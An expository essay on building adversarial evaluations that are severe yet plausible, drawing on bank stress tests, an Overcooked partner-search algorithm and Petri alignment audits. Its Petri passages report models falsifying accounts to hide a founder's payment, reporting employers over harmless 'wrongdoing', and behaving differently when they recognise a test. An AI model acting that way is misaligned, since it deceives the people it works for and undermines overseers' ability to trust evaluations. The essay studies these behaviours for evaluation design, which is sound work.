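# Designing adversarial evaluations that are severe without being implausible

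## What an adversarial evaluation is for, and how it can mislead

An adversarial evaluation is a test in which people or an algorithm choose the conditions because the tested system is likely to do badly in them. Ordinary tests sample typical conditions and yield an average, which is of little use when the worst cases matter most. A bank that earns well for nine years and collapses in the tenth can have a respectable average, and so can a software agent that handles 999 requests properly and deletes a database on the thousandth. A scenario is one complete set of test conditions, such as an economic path, a partner's behaviour in a shared task or a simulated conversation.

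A determined tester can always find a scenario in which a system fails, just as any bank fails a stress test if the imagined recession is deep enough. Scenarios therefore have to be both severe, meaning that they cause the tested system considerable harm or lost performance, and plausible, meaning that they could credibly arise in its actual use. These requirements are hard to meet together because most of the worst things that could happen are unlikely. Results mean little when a system passes scenarios that are too mild or fails ones that are far-fetched.

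### A bank, a cook and a laptop

The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 large banks against an imagined recession in which unemployment climbs to 10 percent, house prices fall by 30 percent, commercial property prices by 39 percent and share prices by 58 percent. Its models projected each bank's losses and income over about two years. The key measure is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which is a bank's core shareholder capital as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Ally Financial's ratio, for example, fell from 10.2 percent to 7.8 percent (*Appendix A*). The banks' projected losses totaled nearly $708 billion, but all 32 stayed above the regulatory minimum of 4.5 percent. The Federal Reserve says its scenarios "are not forecasts". A supervisor who uses one only needs to believe that such a recession could happen.

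To say how easily a scenario could happen, an economist needs a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Unemployment of 5 percent gets a high probability, 10 percent a low one and 40 percent almost none. The distribution also has to cover combinations. Soaring unemployment and booming house prices have each happened, but both at once should get a lower probability than either one.

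The cooking case comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and must make soup without getting in each other's way. Researchers use it to study agents, which here are programs that each control one cook. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action given the state of the kitchen. Both cooks receive the same score, the reward for the soup, so neither gains by outdoing the other. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for partners with whom a given agent does badly. In one of the paper's kitchens, the players can cook with onions or tomatoes, and an agent that has only ever worked with onions might coordinate badly with a partner who keeps fetching tomatoes. Human partners can be awkward in similar ways. But when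 the algorithm was set only to lower the score, one of the partners it found stood still in a corner.

The algorithm draws these partners from a generative model, which has learned from many examples and produces new ones like them. The examples here were recorded games between simulated cooks who cooperate. The model turns a short list of numbers into a partner, and the space of all such lists is its latent space. The numbers are not labelled with traits such as "prefers onions", but changing them slightly usually changes the partner a little, and changing them more usually changes it a lot. This lets the algorithm search the latent space for a partner that gives the agent trouble.

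The third case is a language model faced with a temptation. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, automates such tests. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test and in what setting. One language model, the auditor, invents the details (a company, its files, its staff) and holds a long conversation with the model under test, the target. Another model reads the transcript and scores the target's conduct. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to put models to work on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is winding up his company. The accounts show a $35,000 transfer to Marcus, who tells the model that the line is outdated and asks it to clean up the file. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaced the transfer with a bland entry for a reserve. In 20 runs per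 model, GPT-5.5 tampered with the records 13 times, DeepSeek V4 all 20 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never.

### Severe scenarios and severe tests

So far "severe" has described scenarios in which things go badly. Philosophers of science use the word for a property of tests, and an evaluation can be severe in one sense but not the other. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) sets two conditions that data must meet to count as evidence for a claim. The data must agree with the claim, so that the claim passes, and the claim must have been unlikely to pass so well if it were false. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) applies this idea to algorithms, where a claim gains support by surviving a test that very probably would have caught a flaw in the claim if there were one.

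Mayo illustrates the idea with the temperature of a body of water. A hundred measurements average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of one degree. The claim that the true mean is above 151 passes with a severity of 0.84, because if the mean were only 151, the average would be 152 or lower 84 percent of the time. The claim that the mean is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16, because a true mean of 153 would usually have produced a higher average than the one observed. Severity of this kind therefore depends on the claim as well as on the test and its result.

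The Federal Reserve's recession scenario shows that an adversarial evaluation can be severe and still miss a serious weakness. Its loss of $708 billion is severe by any measure. But interest rates fall in the scenario, the three-month rate to 0.1 percent and the ten-year rate to 2.3 percent, and falling rates raise the value of bonds that certain large banks count towards their capital. A bank whose main weakness is a sharp rise in rates could therefore pass without revealing it. Whatever the bank lost on property, its pass would be no evidence that it could withstand such a rise.

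Failures have to meet the same standard. An agent does badly with a partner who stands in a corner, but a much better agent or a patient human would too, so the low score is not evidence that this agent is bad at cooperating.

A scenario with almost nothing at stake can also be a revealing test. In trials with Petri, Anthropic gave models routine office work at fictional organisations and buried signs of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report their employer to outsiders even when the "wrongdoing" was dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Clean water harms nobody, so a model weighing harm had nothing to report. Anthropic suggests the models may have been following a familiar story. A scenario with real toxic waste would have hidden this fault, because a model weighing harm would also have had reason to report it.

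Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used an equally ordinary setting. The auditor gives the target model a debugging task that includes an impossible test and tells it not to modify the tests. The stakes are low, but a model with a habit of cheating has every reason to cheat here, so leaving the tests alone is some evidence that a model lacks that habit.

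### The two errors in numbers

A pass is better evidence that a system is sound when the test catches more of the faulty ones. Suppose that 20 of every 100 systems have a serious fault and that sound systems always pass. If a mild test catches only 10 percent of the faulty systems, 18 of them pass along with the 80 sound ones. A system that passes then has an 18.4 percent chance of being faulty, less than two points below the 20 percent chance before the test. If a more demanding test catches 90 percent of the faulty systems, only two of them pass, and the chance that a passing system is faulty falls to 2.4 percent.

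Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the general rule in terms of odds:

odds of a fault after the test = odds before the test × Λ

Here Λ, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the result if the system is faulty divided by its probability if the system is sound. The odds of a fault start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. A pass on the mild test multiplies them by 0.9, and a pass on the demanding test by 0.1. Even if mild tests were independent, it would take 22 passes on them to lower the odds as much as one pass on the demanding test. They seldom are independent, because a fault that escapes one mild test tends to escape the next for the same reason. This arithmetic supports a warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that risks are not necessarily low just because a red team, a group that searches a system for weaknesses, reports none, particularly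 if the team had limited access or resources.

A test can also err in the opposite direction, with a scenario so far-fetched that 95 percent of sound and faulty systems alike fail it. If 20 of 100 systems are faulty, then 19 faulty and 76 sound systems fail. A system that fails therefore has a 20 percent chance of being faulty, the same as before the test. So does a system that passes, since one of the five that pass is faulty.

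| Test | Faulty systems that pass (of 20) | Sound systems that pass (of 80) | Chance of a fault after a pass | Chance of a fault after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18 | 80 | 18.4% | 100% |
| Demanding | 2 | 80 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Far-fetched | 1 | 4 | 20% | 20% |

Real tests are rarely as useless as the one in the bottom row, but they can come close. Kaur considers a procedure that provokes harm from 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones. If we start with the same 20 percent suspicion that a model is unsafe, a failure on this test raises it only to 20.9 percent. A developer could truthfully say that the procedure "works on 90 percent of unsafe models", but the same could be true of a procedure that almost never provokes harm from acceptable ones. For this reason, Kaur argues against judging a test by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which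 an attack succeeds.

Implausibility can also make a pass less reliable. Many capable language models recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, and they may then act more cautiously than they would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) treats this as a growing threat to alignment evaluations. If half of the faulty systems in the demanding test recognise it and behave well, 11 of the 20 pass instead of 2, and the chance of a fault after a pass rises from 2.4 to 12.1 percent. The scenario's artificiality weakens the test as mildness would, even though the scenario is no milder than before.

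In practice, the tester has to estimate these rates. For faulty systems, Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the procedure on a reference model known to have the fault and counting how often the procedure elicits it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the resulting rate. The rate for sound systems is harder to estimate, because someone first has to establish that a system is sound.

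The 20 percent figure raises a dispute about whether to combine a base rate with a test's error probabilities. Mayo and Morey, in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, object to doing so. They hold that the resulting quantities are irrelevant to evaluating tests and draw attention away from the evidence. On Mayo's approach, one would say that a pass on the demanding test supports "this system is sound" with a severity of 0.9, and a pass on the mild test with a severity of 0.1, without considering the proportion of faulty systems. Dethier reviews the argument over whether classical statistics commits the base-rate fallacy (confusing the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with that of the hypothesis given the evidence). He finds that Mayo has the better of some exchanges but is unlikely to win over anyone who was not already sympathetic.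 The dispute matters little for designing tests, because both camps much prefer the demanding test to the mild one. It starts to matter when someone has to decide whether to release a system, since it is hard to see how to do that without at least a rough idea of how common the fault is.

### Searching for the worst plausible scenario

Testers in all three settings face a problem of the same form: among the scenarios that are plausible enough to use, choose the one with the greatest severity. Write L(s) for the severity of a scenario s, p(s) for its plausibility and c for the lowest plausibility the tester will accept. The task is then to

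maximise L(s) over all scenarios s with p(s) ≥ c.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, had specified that stress scenarios should be plausible and severe and should suggest ways to reduce risk. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009) turns these criteria into a procedure for bank portfolios. It uses a probability distribution to define a region of plausible scenarios, then systematically searches that region for the worst loss. Mokinski (2017) fixes the severity first. The user chooses how probable a worse scenario should be, which sets the severity level, and the method then picks the most probable scenario at that level.

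Either way, the user still has to supply the hard parts, and the choice of threshold alone can decide the result. For example, a hypothetical bank with six percentage points of capital to spare might lose five in a once-in-a-century recession and eight in a once-in-a-millennium one. The same bank passes if the threshold is one year in 100 and fails if it is one in 1,000.

Severity is not easy to measure either. Compared with the year before, the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario had steeper falls in share prices (58 percent against 50) and commercial property prices (39 against 30), but a much shallower fall in national output (4.6 against 7.8). The banks' combined capital ratio dropped by 1.6 percentage points, less than in other recent years, partly because their interest income had improved. Which year's scenario was more severe depends on whether one looks at the economy or at the banks,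 and on which banks. Economists can judge plausibility against decades of recessions, but there is no comparable record of founders asking a laptop agent to tidy away a payment to themselves. Lynch and colleagues say that how much their findings should change anyone's view of the risk depends partly on whether a similar setup could plausibly arise in a real deployment.

Another problem with this formula is that the scenario with the greatest loss, L(s), may not be the one that best separates faulty systems from sound ones. A human player might plausibly leave to answer the door, so a search for the lowest score could easily select a partner who stands idle for a while. One remedy is to search for high regret instead of a low score. Regret is the difference between the best score anyone could get in the scenario and the score the tested system gets there. An idle partner produces little regret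 because nobody could score well with him.

### Training a system and judging it

Much of the work on adversarial scenarios, including the cooking-game algorithm, was meant for training. In Chaudhary and colleagues' set-up, the adversary looks for partners that the agent struggles with, the agent practises with them until it copes, and the adversary moves on to others. A useless partner wastes some computing time, but the agent still improves if enough of the partners are instructive, and nobody has to decide what any single low score means. In an evaluation, somebody does have to decide, so a useless scenario produces a wrong verdict on a system or a bank.

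After training their agents, Chaudhary and colleagues tested them with 40 human partners rather than the adversary's partners. In the more complex of two kitchens, their agent scored 38 percent better with people than the previous best method, and in the other it did about equally well. That is good evidence that training against the adversary helps an agent play with people. The experiment was not designed to show whether the adversary's partners would make a good test. They would certainly make a poor one for the agent that had trained with them, since it might pass only because it had learned those partners.

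Petri, by contrast, is for judging models, and Anthropic has made it part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Federal Reserve's test is also for judging, and its results ordinarily help determine how much capital each bank must hold, though the Board voted in February 2026 to leave those requirements unchanged until 2027. A training adversary should fit its scenarios to the weaknesses of one agent, but doing the same in a test meant for judging can make the results misleading. Lynch and colleagues developed the Marcus scenario largely by testing it on two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and they caution that a low rate of tampering in another model may mean only that they had not found the version that would have led it to tamper.

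## What it means for a scenario to be plausible

A search for the worst scenario above some minimum plausibility, c, treats plausibility as something a tester can measure. People who write scenarios for a living do not agree on what they would be measuring. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, found no consensus on what the word means or how to apply it. In practice it covers at least five things:

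1. Probability: the scenario is likely enough under a distribution that the tester has stated. Bank stress testers often use Mahalanobis distance here, which measures how far a set of economic figures lies from the average, allowing for how the figures move together.
2. Coherence: the parts of the scenario fit together. High unemployment with soaring wages needs an explanation that high unemployment with flat wages does not.
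3. Ordinary agency: someone with ordinary aims and competence could behave this way. A cook who keeps fetching the wrong vegetable qualifies, and one who spends the whole game in a corner does not.
4. Realism: a judge cannot easily tell the scenario from a record of actual use.
5. Defensibility: the experts or members of the public who must accept the result regard the scenario as fair.

Most everyday scenarios pass or fail on all five counts together, which is presumably why people have long used one word for all of them. But someone could write a realistic transcript of something that never happens, and judges sometimes mistake real conversations for tests. A good novel is coherent without being probable. Defensibility depends on who is asked and how the discussion goes. Selin (2014), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, describes a project at Arizona State University that wrote scenarios about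 nanotechnology, asked the public which futures it preferred, and used the answers to refine them. That may give a scenario legitimacy, but preferring a future does not make it more likely. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, distinguish plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability for this sort of reason, and consider a scenario plausible if there is enough evidence that it could occur.

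### A pandemic recession, imagined in 2019

Suppose that in 2019 a bank supervisor had proposed testing banks against a recession that began with a pandemic. No recession since the Second World War had begun that way, and the US unemployment rate had never risen by even two percentage points in a month since monthly records began in 1948. In April 2020 it rose by more than ten, from 4.4 to 14.8 percent. An economist who had fitted a bell curve to the earlier monthly changes would have put the probability of such a rise at almost zero.

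The scenario was still plausible, and the supervisor could have explained why. Influenza pandemics had struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. People who fear infection, or whose governments tell them to stay at home, stop going to restaurants and shops, and the staff lose their jobs. The story is coherent, and everyone in it behaves as ordinary people would. Its realism could not be judged, because there was no modern record to compare it with. Its probability depends on which history the economist uses. The event seems impossible from unemployment figures alone, but pandemics happen every few decades, though they are seldom severe enough to stop an economy. Any estimate would have been rough, because there was perhaps one sufficiently severe case in a century.

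### Why detailed stories seem likely

The case for the pandemic scenario rests heavily on its coherence, which is a risky guide because people mistake coherence for probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people readily break the rule that two events together are never more probable than either one alone. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, to 142 undergraduates and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

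At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe, although adding it could only make the scenario less probable. Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, but a similar misreading cannot explain the Istanbul result because no participant there saw both versions of a question. Students made the same mistake with disasters, estimating a 2.2 percent probability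 for a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and 3.1 percent for a Californian earthquake that causes such a flood.

Knowing the subject did not help much either. When physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, they rated an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone in 91 percent of direct comparisons. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke the error, so these rates do not show how often scenario writers make it. Still, many of the Istanbul forecasters had used scenarios in their work.

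The experiments also suggest a partial remedy, which is to ask for counts instead of percentages. When students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave the higher figure to the combination. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate was 25 percent, and it fell to 11 percent among those who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

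This matters for automated audits, which use invented detail as part of their method. In the story of Marcus and his laptop, the winding-up of the company, the $35,000 and the "outdated" line in the accounts each make the situation more convincing but also rarer. That rarity is not a reason to reject the scenario, because any scenario specified down to the last file name has a probability close to zero. It is more useful to estimate how common this kind of situation is, by asking how many of 100,000 business owners who let an agent keep their books will ask it to disguise a payment. Answering that requires counting cases, as the students did in the version with fewer errors, so the quality of the story no longer affects the estimate.

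### The likeliest sequence is not a typical one

The most likely single scenario can belong to a very unlikely kind of scenario. If a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time is flipped 100 times, the most likely sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely. Yet 100 heads will almost certainly never come up, because only one sequence has 100 heads, while about 1.4 × 10²⁸ have exactly 60. Together, the sequences with between 50 and 70 heads account for about 97 percent of the probability.

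Information theory has a definition that captures this. A sequence x of n flips is typical if

| −(1/n) log₂ p(x) − H | ≤ ε

where p(x) is the probability of the sequence, ε is a small tolerance and H is the entropy, the average surprise per flip in bits. For this coin H is 0.971. With ε set at 0.06, the typical sequences are exactly those with 50 to 70 heads. The all-heads sequence has a surprise of only 0.737 bits per flip, so it fails the test for being too unsurprising. A rule that merely demands p(s) ≥ c would let it through, since such a rule sets a floor on probability and no ceiling.

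For quantities that vary continuously, density (probability per unit of space) takes the place of probability, and the densest point likewise becomes less like a typical sample as the number of variables grows. A bell curve in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in each, is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples from it lie at a distance of about σ√d. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a bell curve over images whose centre is a plain grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, but no sample looks like it. Trained generative models behave similarly. One that had learned from photographs of frogs, ships and trucks gave a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to such photographs, although it never produced house numbers itself.

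An adversary will exploit a gap like this if a high score lies inside it. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *StressDream*, where they searched for accidents in the output of video world models, which are generative models that predict what a robot or car will see after it takes an action. The model generates each video from a list of random numbers, and their method adjusts the list until the video shows, say, a collision. In their driving model the list has 921,600 entries, so a typical list is at a distance very close to 960 from the list of all zeros. The method penalises a list by the square of its deviation from 960, and adds two further penalties for patterns that random noise would not contain.

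To test the penalties, Seo and colleagues simulated a car whose steering reversed at random 20 percent of the time. They knew the true rules of motion, so they could work out which of 5,000 drives might end in the danger zone. With the penalties, the method found most of the drives that could fail and raised few false alarms, while without them it produced many failures that could not have happened. The search could still find failures when limited to typical noise, because a list can have the statistical properties of random noise and still lead to a crash.

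Testers have to use typicality with care outside simple cases. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that typical sets are hard to extend beyond distributions such as those with independent components, as in the coin flips, without losing the property that makes them useful. A learned model can also be wrong about what is typical. In an experiment with a known true distribution, *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) reports that almost all real samples were typical of each learned model, but only about 40 percent of the models' own samples were typical of the real distribution. A tester who relied on such a model to judge plausibility would accept many implausible scenarios.

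### Should plausibility depend on probability at all?

Scenario planners, who write contrasting accounts of the future for companies and governments to prepare for, have argued for decades about whether to use probabilities. The oil company Shell avoided them in the 1970s and 1980s, while other planners insisted on them. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, trace the history of the two terms and find that treating them as an either/or choice has shaped the divisions between schools of scenario planning. They propose a range of ways to combine the two instead.

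A serious argument for keeping probability out of judgments of plausibility is that probabilities must add up to one across all possible outcomes, so a planner needs a complete list before assigning any. Any outcome missing from the list gets a probability of zero, and the most damaging surprises tend to be missing. The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed asking instead how surprised a person would be if an outcome occurred. Several incompatible outcomes can all be unsurprising, and a planner who thinks of another can add it without revising the rest. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, argues that Shackle's theory justifies both using plausibility without probability and attending to extremes. A defender of probability can set some aside for "anything else", but a bank cannot work out from that what to prepare for.

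The argument for estimating a scenario's likelihood is that decisions depend on it. Higher capital requirements have costs, and whether a scenario justifies them depends partly on how likely it is. Climate scientists had the same dispute in 2001. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, held that the first step is to assess how likely global warming is. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes without trying to guess the likeliest. But if researchers leave out the odds, readers will supply their own, and the Istanbul experiment suggests that those estimates will be unreliable.

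Asking people for "plausible" extremes also seems to do little to widen the range of futures they consider. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues showed 264 people diagrams of the forces behind British house prices and English COVID-19 deaths, then asked for a high and a low future value. They asked some people for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. With the simpler house-price diagram, the average gap between high and low was £66,000 for "probable", £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 for "surprising". With the more complicated one, "plausible" gave a slightly narrower gap than "probable". Across both diagrams, "plausible" widened the range of house prices a little and made no significant difference for deaths, while "surprising" widened both. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude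 that people judge plausibility, like probability, by what has happened before.

That result counts against the hope that a change of vocabulary will stop planners from relying on the past. It doesn't address Shackle's point about incomplete lists, because the participants, who were not professional planners, only had to give a more extreme number and never had to think of a new kind of event. Test designers who ask for "severe but plausible" scenarios may well get milder ones than they intended.

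Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, seem to offer the best solution. They treat plausibility as a combination of likelihood and the strength of the knowledge behind it, and want analysts to state both, giving the likelihood as a range when a single number would be too precise. In 2019, an analyst might have put the likelihood of a pandemic recession at "between 0.2 and 4 percent a year, on weak evidence". If the minimum for plausibility is 1 percent a year, the scenario qualifies on the upper figure but not on the lower one. Someone still has to choose which figure to use, but others can now see that choice and dispute it.

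### Plausible in which population?

A scenario's probability also depends on the population of conversations being considered. "One conversation in a million" means little until someone specifies which conversations, and that choice can determine whether the scenario belongs in the test.

Suppose that a developer allows any scenario that occurs in at least one of every 100,000 conversations, and that honest users never ask the model to disguise a payment. If one conversation in 10,000 comes from someone who means harm, and one in 100 of those contains such a request, the overall rate is one in a million and the rule excludes the scenario. Next year, if many more businesses give the model access to their accounts, one conversation in 500 might come from someone who means harm. The rate would then be one in 50,000, and the rule would allow the scenario. The rule could also come to exclude a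 mundane accident that it allows today. For example, users may often paste in the wrong file now but hardly ever do so once the software attaches files for them.

| Scenario (invented rates) | Today's use | Next year's use | Use by people who mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to disguise a payment | 1 in 1,000,000: excluded | 1 in 50,000: allowed | 1 in 100: allowed |
| User pastes in the wrong file by mistake | 1 in 1,000: allowed | 1 in 1,000,000: excluded | 1 in 500,000: excluded |

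Whether to judge a scenario's plausibility against today's use or next year's depends on what the test is supposed to support. Today's use suits a claim about how a system is performing now. Next year's use is better for a decision to release a model, because that decision concerns the people who will use it afterwards, even though nobody has records of that use yet. Volume matters too, because at ten million conversations a day, something that happens once in a million conversations happens about ten times a day.

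Once attackers learn that an odd request works, it stops being rare, so its past frequency is a poor guide to how often they will use it. For a claim about security, what a skilled, malicious person could do therefore matters more than how often anyone has done it. The standard of ordinary agency also depends on whether such people are likely to be present. A cook who stands in a corner would be a strange partner in an experiment with volunteers, but an unremarkable one on a public game server where some players try to spoil the game.

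Testers often decide what counts as plausible without noticing, through the data they use. Seo and colleagues tried to steer two versions of the same driving model towards a collision, one trained on footage that included collisions and one trained on footage without them. Even when steered, the second version could not produce a crash, and its samples matched the description of a collision less well than unsteered samples from the first. Collisions happen on real roads whether or not the footage includes them, and Seo and colleagues accept that their notion of plausibility extends only to what the model supports. Similarly, a tester who draws scenarios from logs of current use has defined plausibility by today's users, and will judge problems that first appear next year to be implausible.

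## Finding the worst scenario within a plausible region: the method from bank stress testing

Bank risk managers have often picked their stress scenarios by hand. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, by Thomas Breuer, Martin Jandačka, Klaus Rheinberger and Martin Summer, replaces the hand-picking with a calculation in four steps:

1. Fit a probability distribution to past values of the risk factors, the economic quantities that drive the bank's losses.
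2. Accept every scenario within a chosen distance, k, of the average.
3. Search the accepted scenarios for the one with the largest expected loss.
4. Work out which factors account for that loss.

### Distance from the average

The distance in step 2 is the Mahalanobis distance. For one factor it is simply the number of standard deviations from the average. For several factors it is

D(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ)]

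where r is the list of factor values in the scenario, μ is the list of their averages, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each factor varies and how each pair moves together. With two factors that lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages and have correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D = √[(z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)].

The middle term shortens the distance when the factors move together in their usual way and lengthens it when they move against each other.

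For example, a bank's losses might depend on two factors. One is the growth shortfall, which is how many percentage points economic growth falls below its average, with a standard deviation of 2. The other is the fall in house prices, also relative to the average, with a standard deviation of 10. Their correlation is 0.5. The bank loses €3 million for each point of growth shortfall and €1 million for each point of house-price fall.

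A tester might consider two scenarios with a shortfall of 6, one with house prices at their average and the other with a price fall of 30. Both have a distance of √12, or 3.46, although the second looks much more extreme because both factors are three standard deviations from their averages, while in the first only the shortfall is. The first is also unusual because house prices usually fall in a deep recession. The losses are €18 million in the first and €48 million in the second, so choosing the first would make the test €30 million less severe without making it more plausible.

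### The worst loss in the region

When the loss is a weighted sum of the factors, with weights a, a formula replaces the search:

maximum loss = k √(aᵀSa)

The square root is the standard deviation of the loss. In the example, the variance of the loss is 3² × 4 + 2 × 3 × 10 + 10² = 196, so the standard deviation is €14 million and the worst loss at distance 3.46 is €48.5 million. This loss occurs at a shortfall of 5.4 and a price fall of 32.2. The tester's second scenario was therefore almost the worst available, but the tester could not have known that without the calculation.

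In step 4, the tester moves one factor at a time to its value in the worst scenario and leaves the others at their averages. The growth shortfall alone produces 34 percent of the maximum loss, and the fall in house prices alone produces 66 percent. These shares add to 100 percent because the loss from each factor doesn't depend on the other. If a recession made falling house prices more costly to the bank, the shares would total less than 100 percent, and a bank that tested one factor at a time would miss the remainder.

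### Filling in the factors that nobody specified

Supervisors and managers often have one event in mind, such as a recession of a certain depth, but no view about the other factors, which still need values. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* compares four ways of choosing those values and proves which ones keep the distance smallest. The proof covers elliptical distributions, such as the bell curve, in which scenarios of equal density form an ellipse. The tester should therefore either set the other factors to their expected values given the fixed ones or let them vary as they usually do in those circumstances.

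In the two-factor example, the expected price fall given a growth shortfall of 6 is 15. Together they have a distance of exactly 3, the same as for the shortfall alone, because the expected price fall doesn't make the scenario any less plausible. The loss is €33 million.

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2008), in *Macro Stress Testing and Worst Case Analysis of Loan Portfolios*, applied the four methods to a bank that lends Swiss francs to Austrian households. They fixed the event as a 20 percent fall of the euro against the franc, which makes such loans much more expensive to repay. The right-hand columns below give their results for the riskier borrowers. In the row for last observed values, the two-factor example assumes that the last observed house prices were 5 points above their average.

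| Value of the other factors | Example: distance | Example: loss (€m) | Franc loans: distance | Franc loans: expected profit (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last observed | 3.79 | 13 | 5.59 | −64,294 |
| Long-run average | 3.46 | 18 | 4.98 | −56,293 |
| Expected, given the fixed factor | 3.00 | 33 | 4.91 | −53,337 |
| Free to vary, given the fixed factor | 3.00 | 33 on average | 4.91 | −54,209 |
| Worst scenario at the same distance, nothing fixed | 3.00 | 42 | 4.91 | −68,023 |

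Using the expected values makes the scenario more severe in the example but milder for the franc loans, so the rule ensures that a scenario is plausible but does not reliably make it severe. The search's scenario for the franc loans, in the bottom row, is both more plausible and more damaging than the one built from last observed values.

### Why irrelevant factors should not matter

Earlier versions of the method defined the region by its probability, for example as the ellipse that contains 99 percent of outcomes. If the factors follow a bell curve, that ellipse has a radius of about 3.0 with two factors and 4.8 with ten. The ellipse grows because typical outcomes lie further from the centre in more dimensions, as they do with the bell curve over images.

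Suppose the tester adds eight factors that have no effect on the bank and no correlation with growth or house prices. The bank's maximum loss still rises from €42.5 million to €67.4 million, because the search leaves the added factors at their averages and uses the region's larger radius to reach a deeper recession. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* describes two risk managers who examine the same bond portfolio, each using a 95 percent region. One divides each yield curve (the interest rates for different loan lengths) into seven segments and gets 150 factors. The other uses fifteen segments, gets 310 factors, and finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as high.

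Breuer's *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss* solves this problem by fixing the distance instead of the probability. Other factors in the model then don't affect whether a given combination of growth and house prices qualifies, because the tester can leave them at their expected values, where they add nothing to the distance. The maximum loss stays at k times €14 million.

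A region of fixed radius contains a smaller share of outcomes as the number of factors grows. A radius of 3.03 contains 99 percent of outcomes with two factors but only 49 percent with ten. With 150 factors, an ordinary year lies at a distance of about 12, so a region of radius 6 excludes practically every actual year. The radius k is therefore a poor measure of how likely a whole scenario is. It makes more sense as a measure of how extreme the loss is. When the loss is a weighted sum of normally distributed factors, the chance of losing more than k standard deviations does not depend on the number of factors. For k = 3.46, it is about 0.03 percent.

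Breuer also points out that the maximum loss depends on how the tester expresses the factors, a problem that fixing the distance does not solve. A 50 percent fall in share prices is as far from zero as a 50 percent rise if the tester measures changes in percentages, but as far from zero as a doubling if the tester uses logarithms. Two testers with the same data can therefore accept different scenarios.

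### A hundred loans in Swiss francs

The method's main demonstration uses portfolios of 100 one-year loans of €10,000 each. The loans are in euros or francs, and the borrowers are rated either B+ (a 2 percent chance of default) or BBB+ (0.1 percent). A borrower defaults if their ability to pay, which depends on GDP and personal luck, falls short of the debt. The other factors are the exchange rate and the interest rates on the two currencies. Each portfolio has an expected profit of about €16,000.

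*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* starts with a 3 percent fall in GDP, a scenario that a manager might well pick by hand. This scenario has a distance of 5.42, and the paper then searches for the worst scenario at the same distance.

| Portfolio | Expected profit if GDP falls 3% (€) | Expected profit in the worst scenario (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Franc loans, B+ | 15,950 | −98,101 |
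| Franc loans, BBB+ | 15,870 | −95,591 |
| Euro loans, B+ | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| Euro loans, BBB+ | 15,811 | 15,626 |

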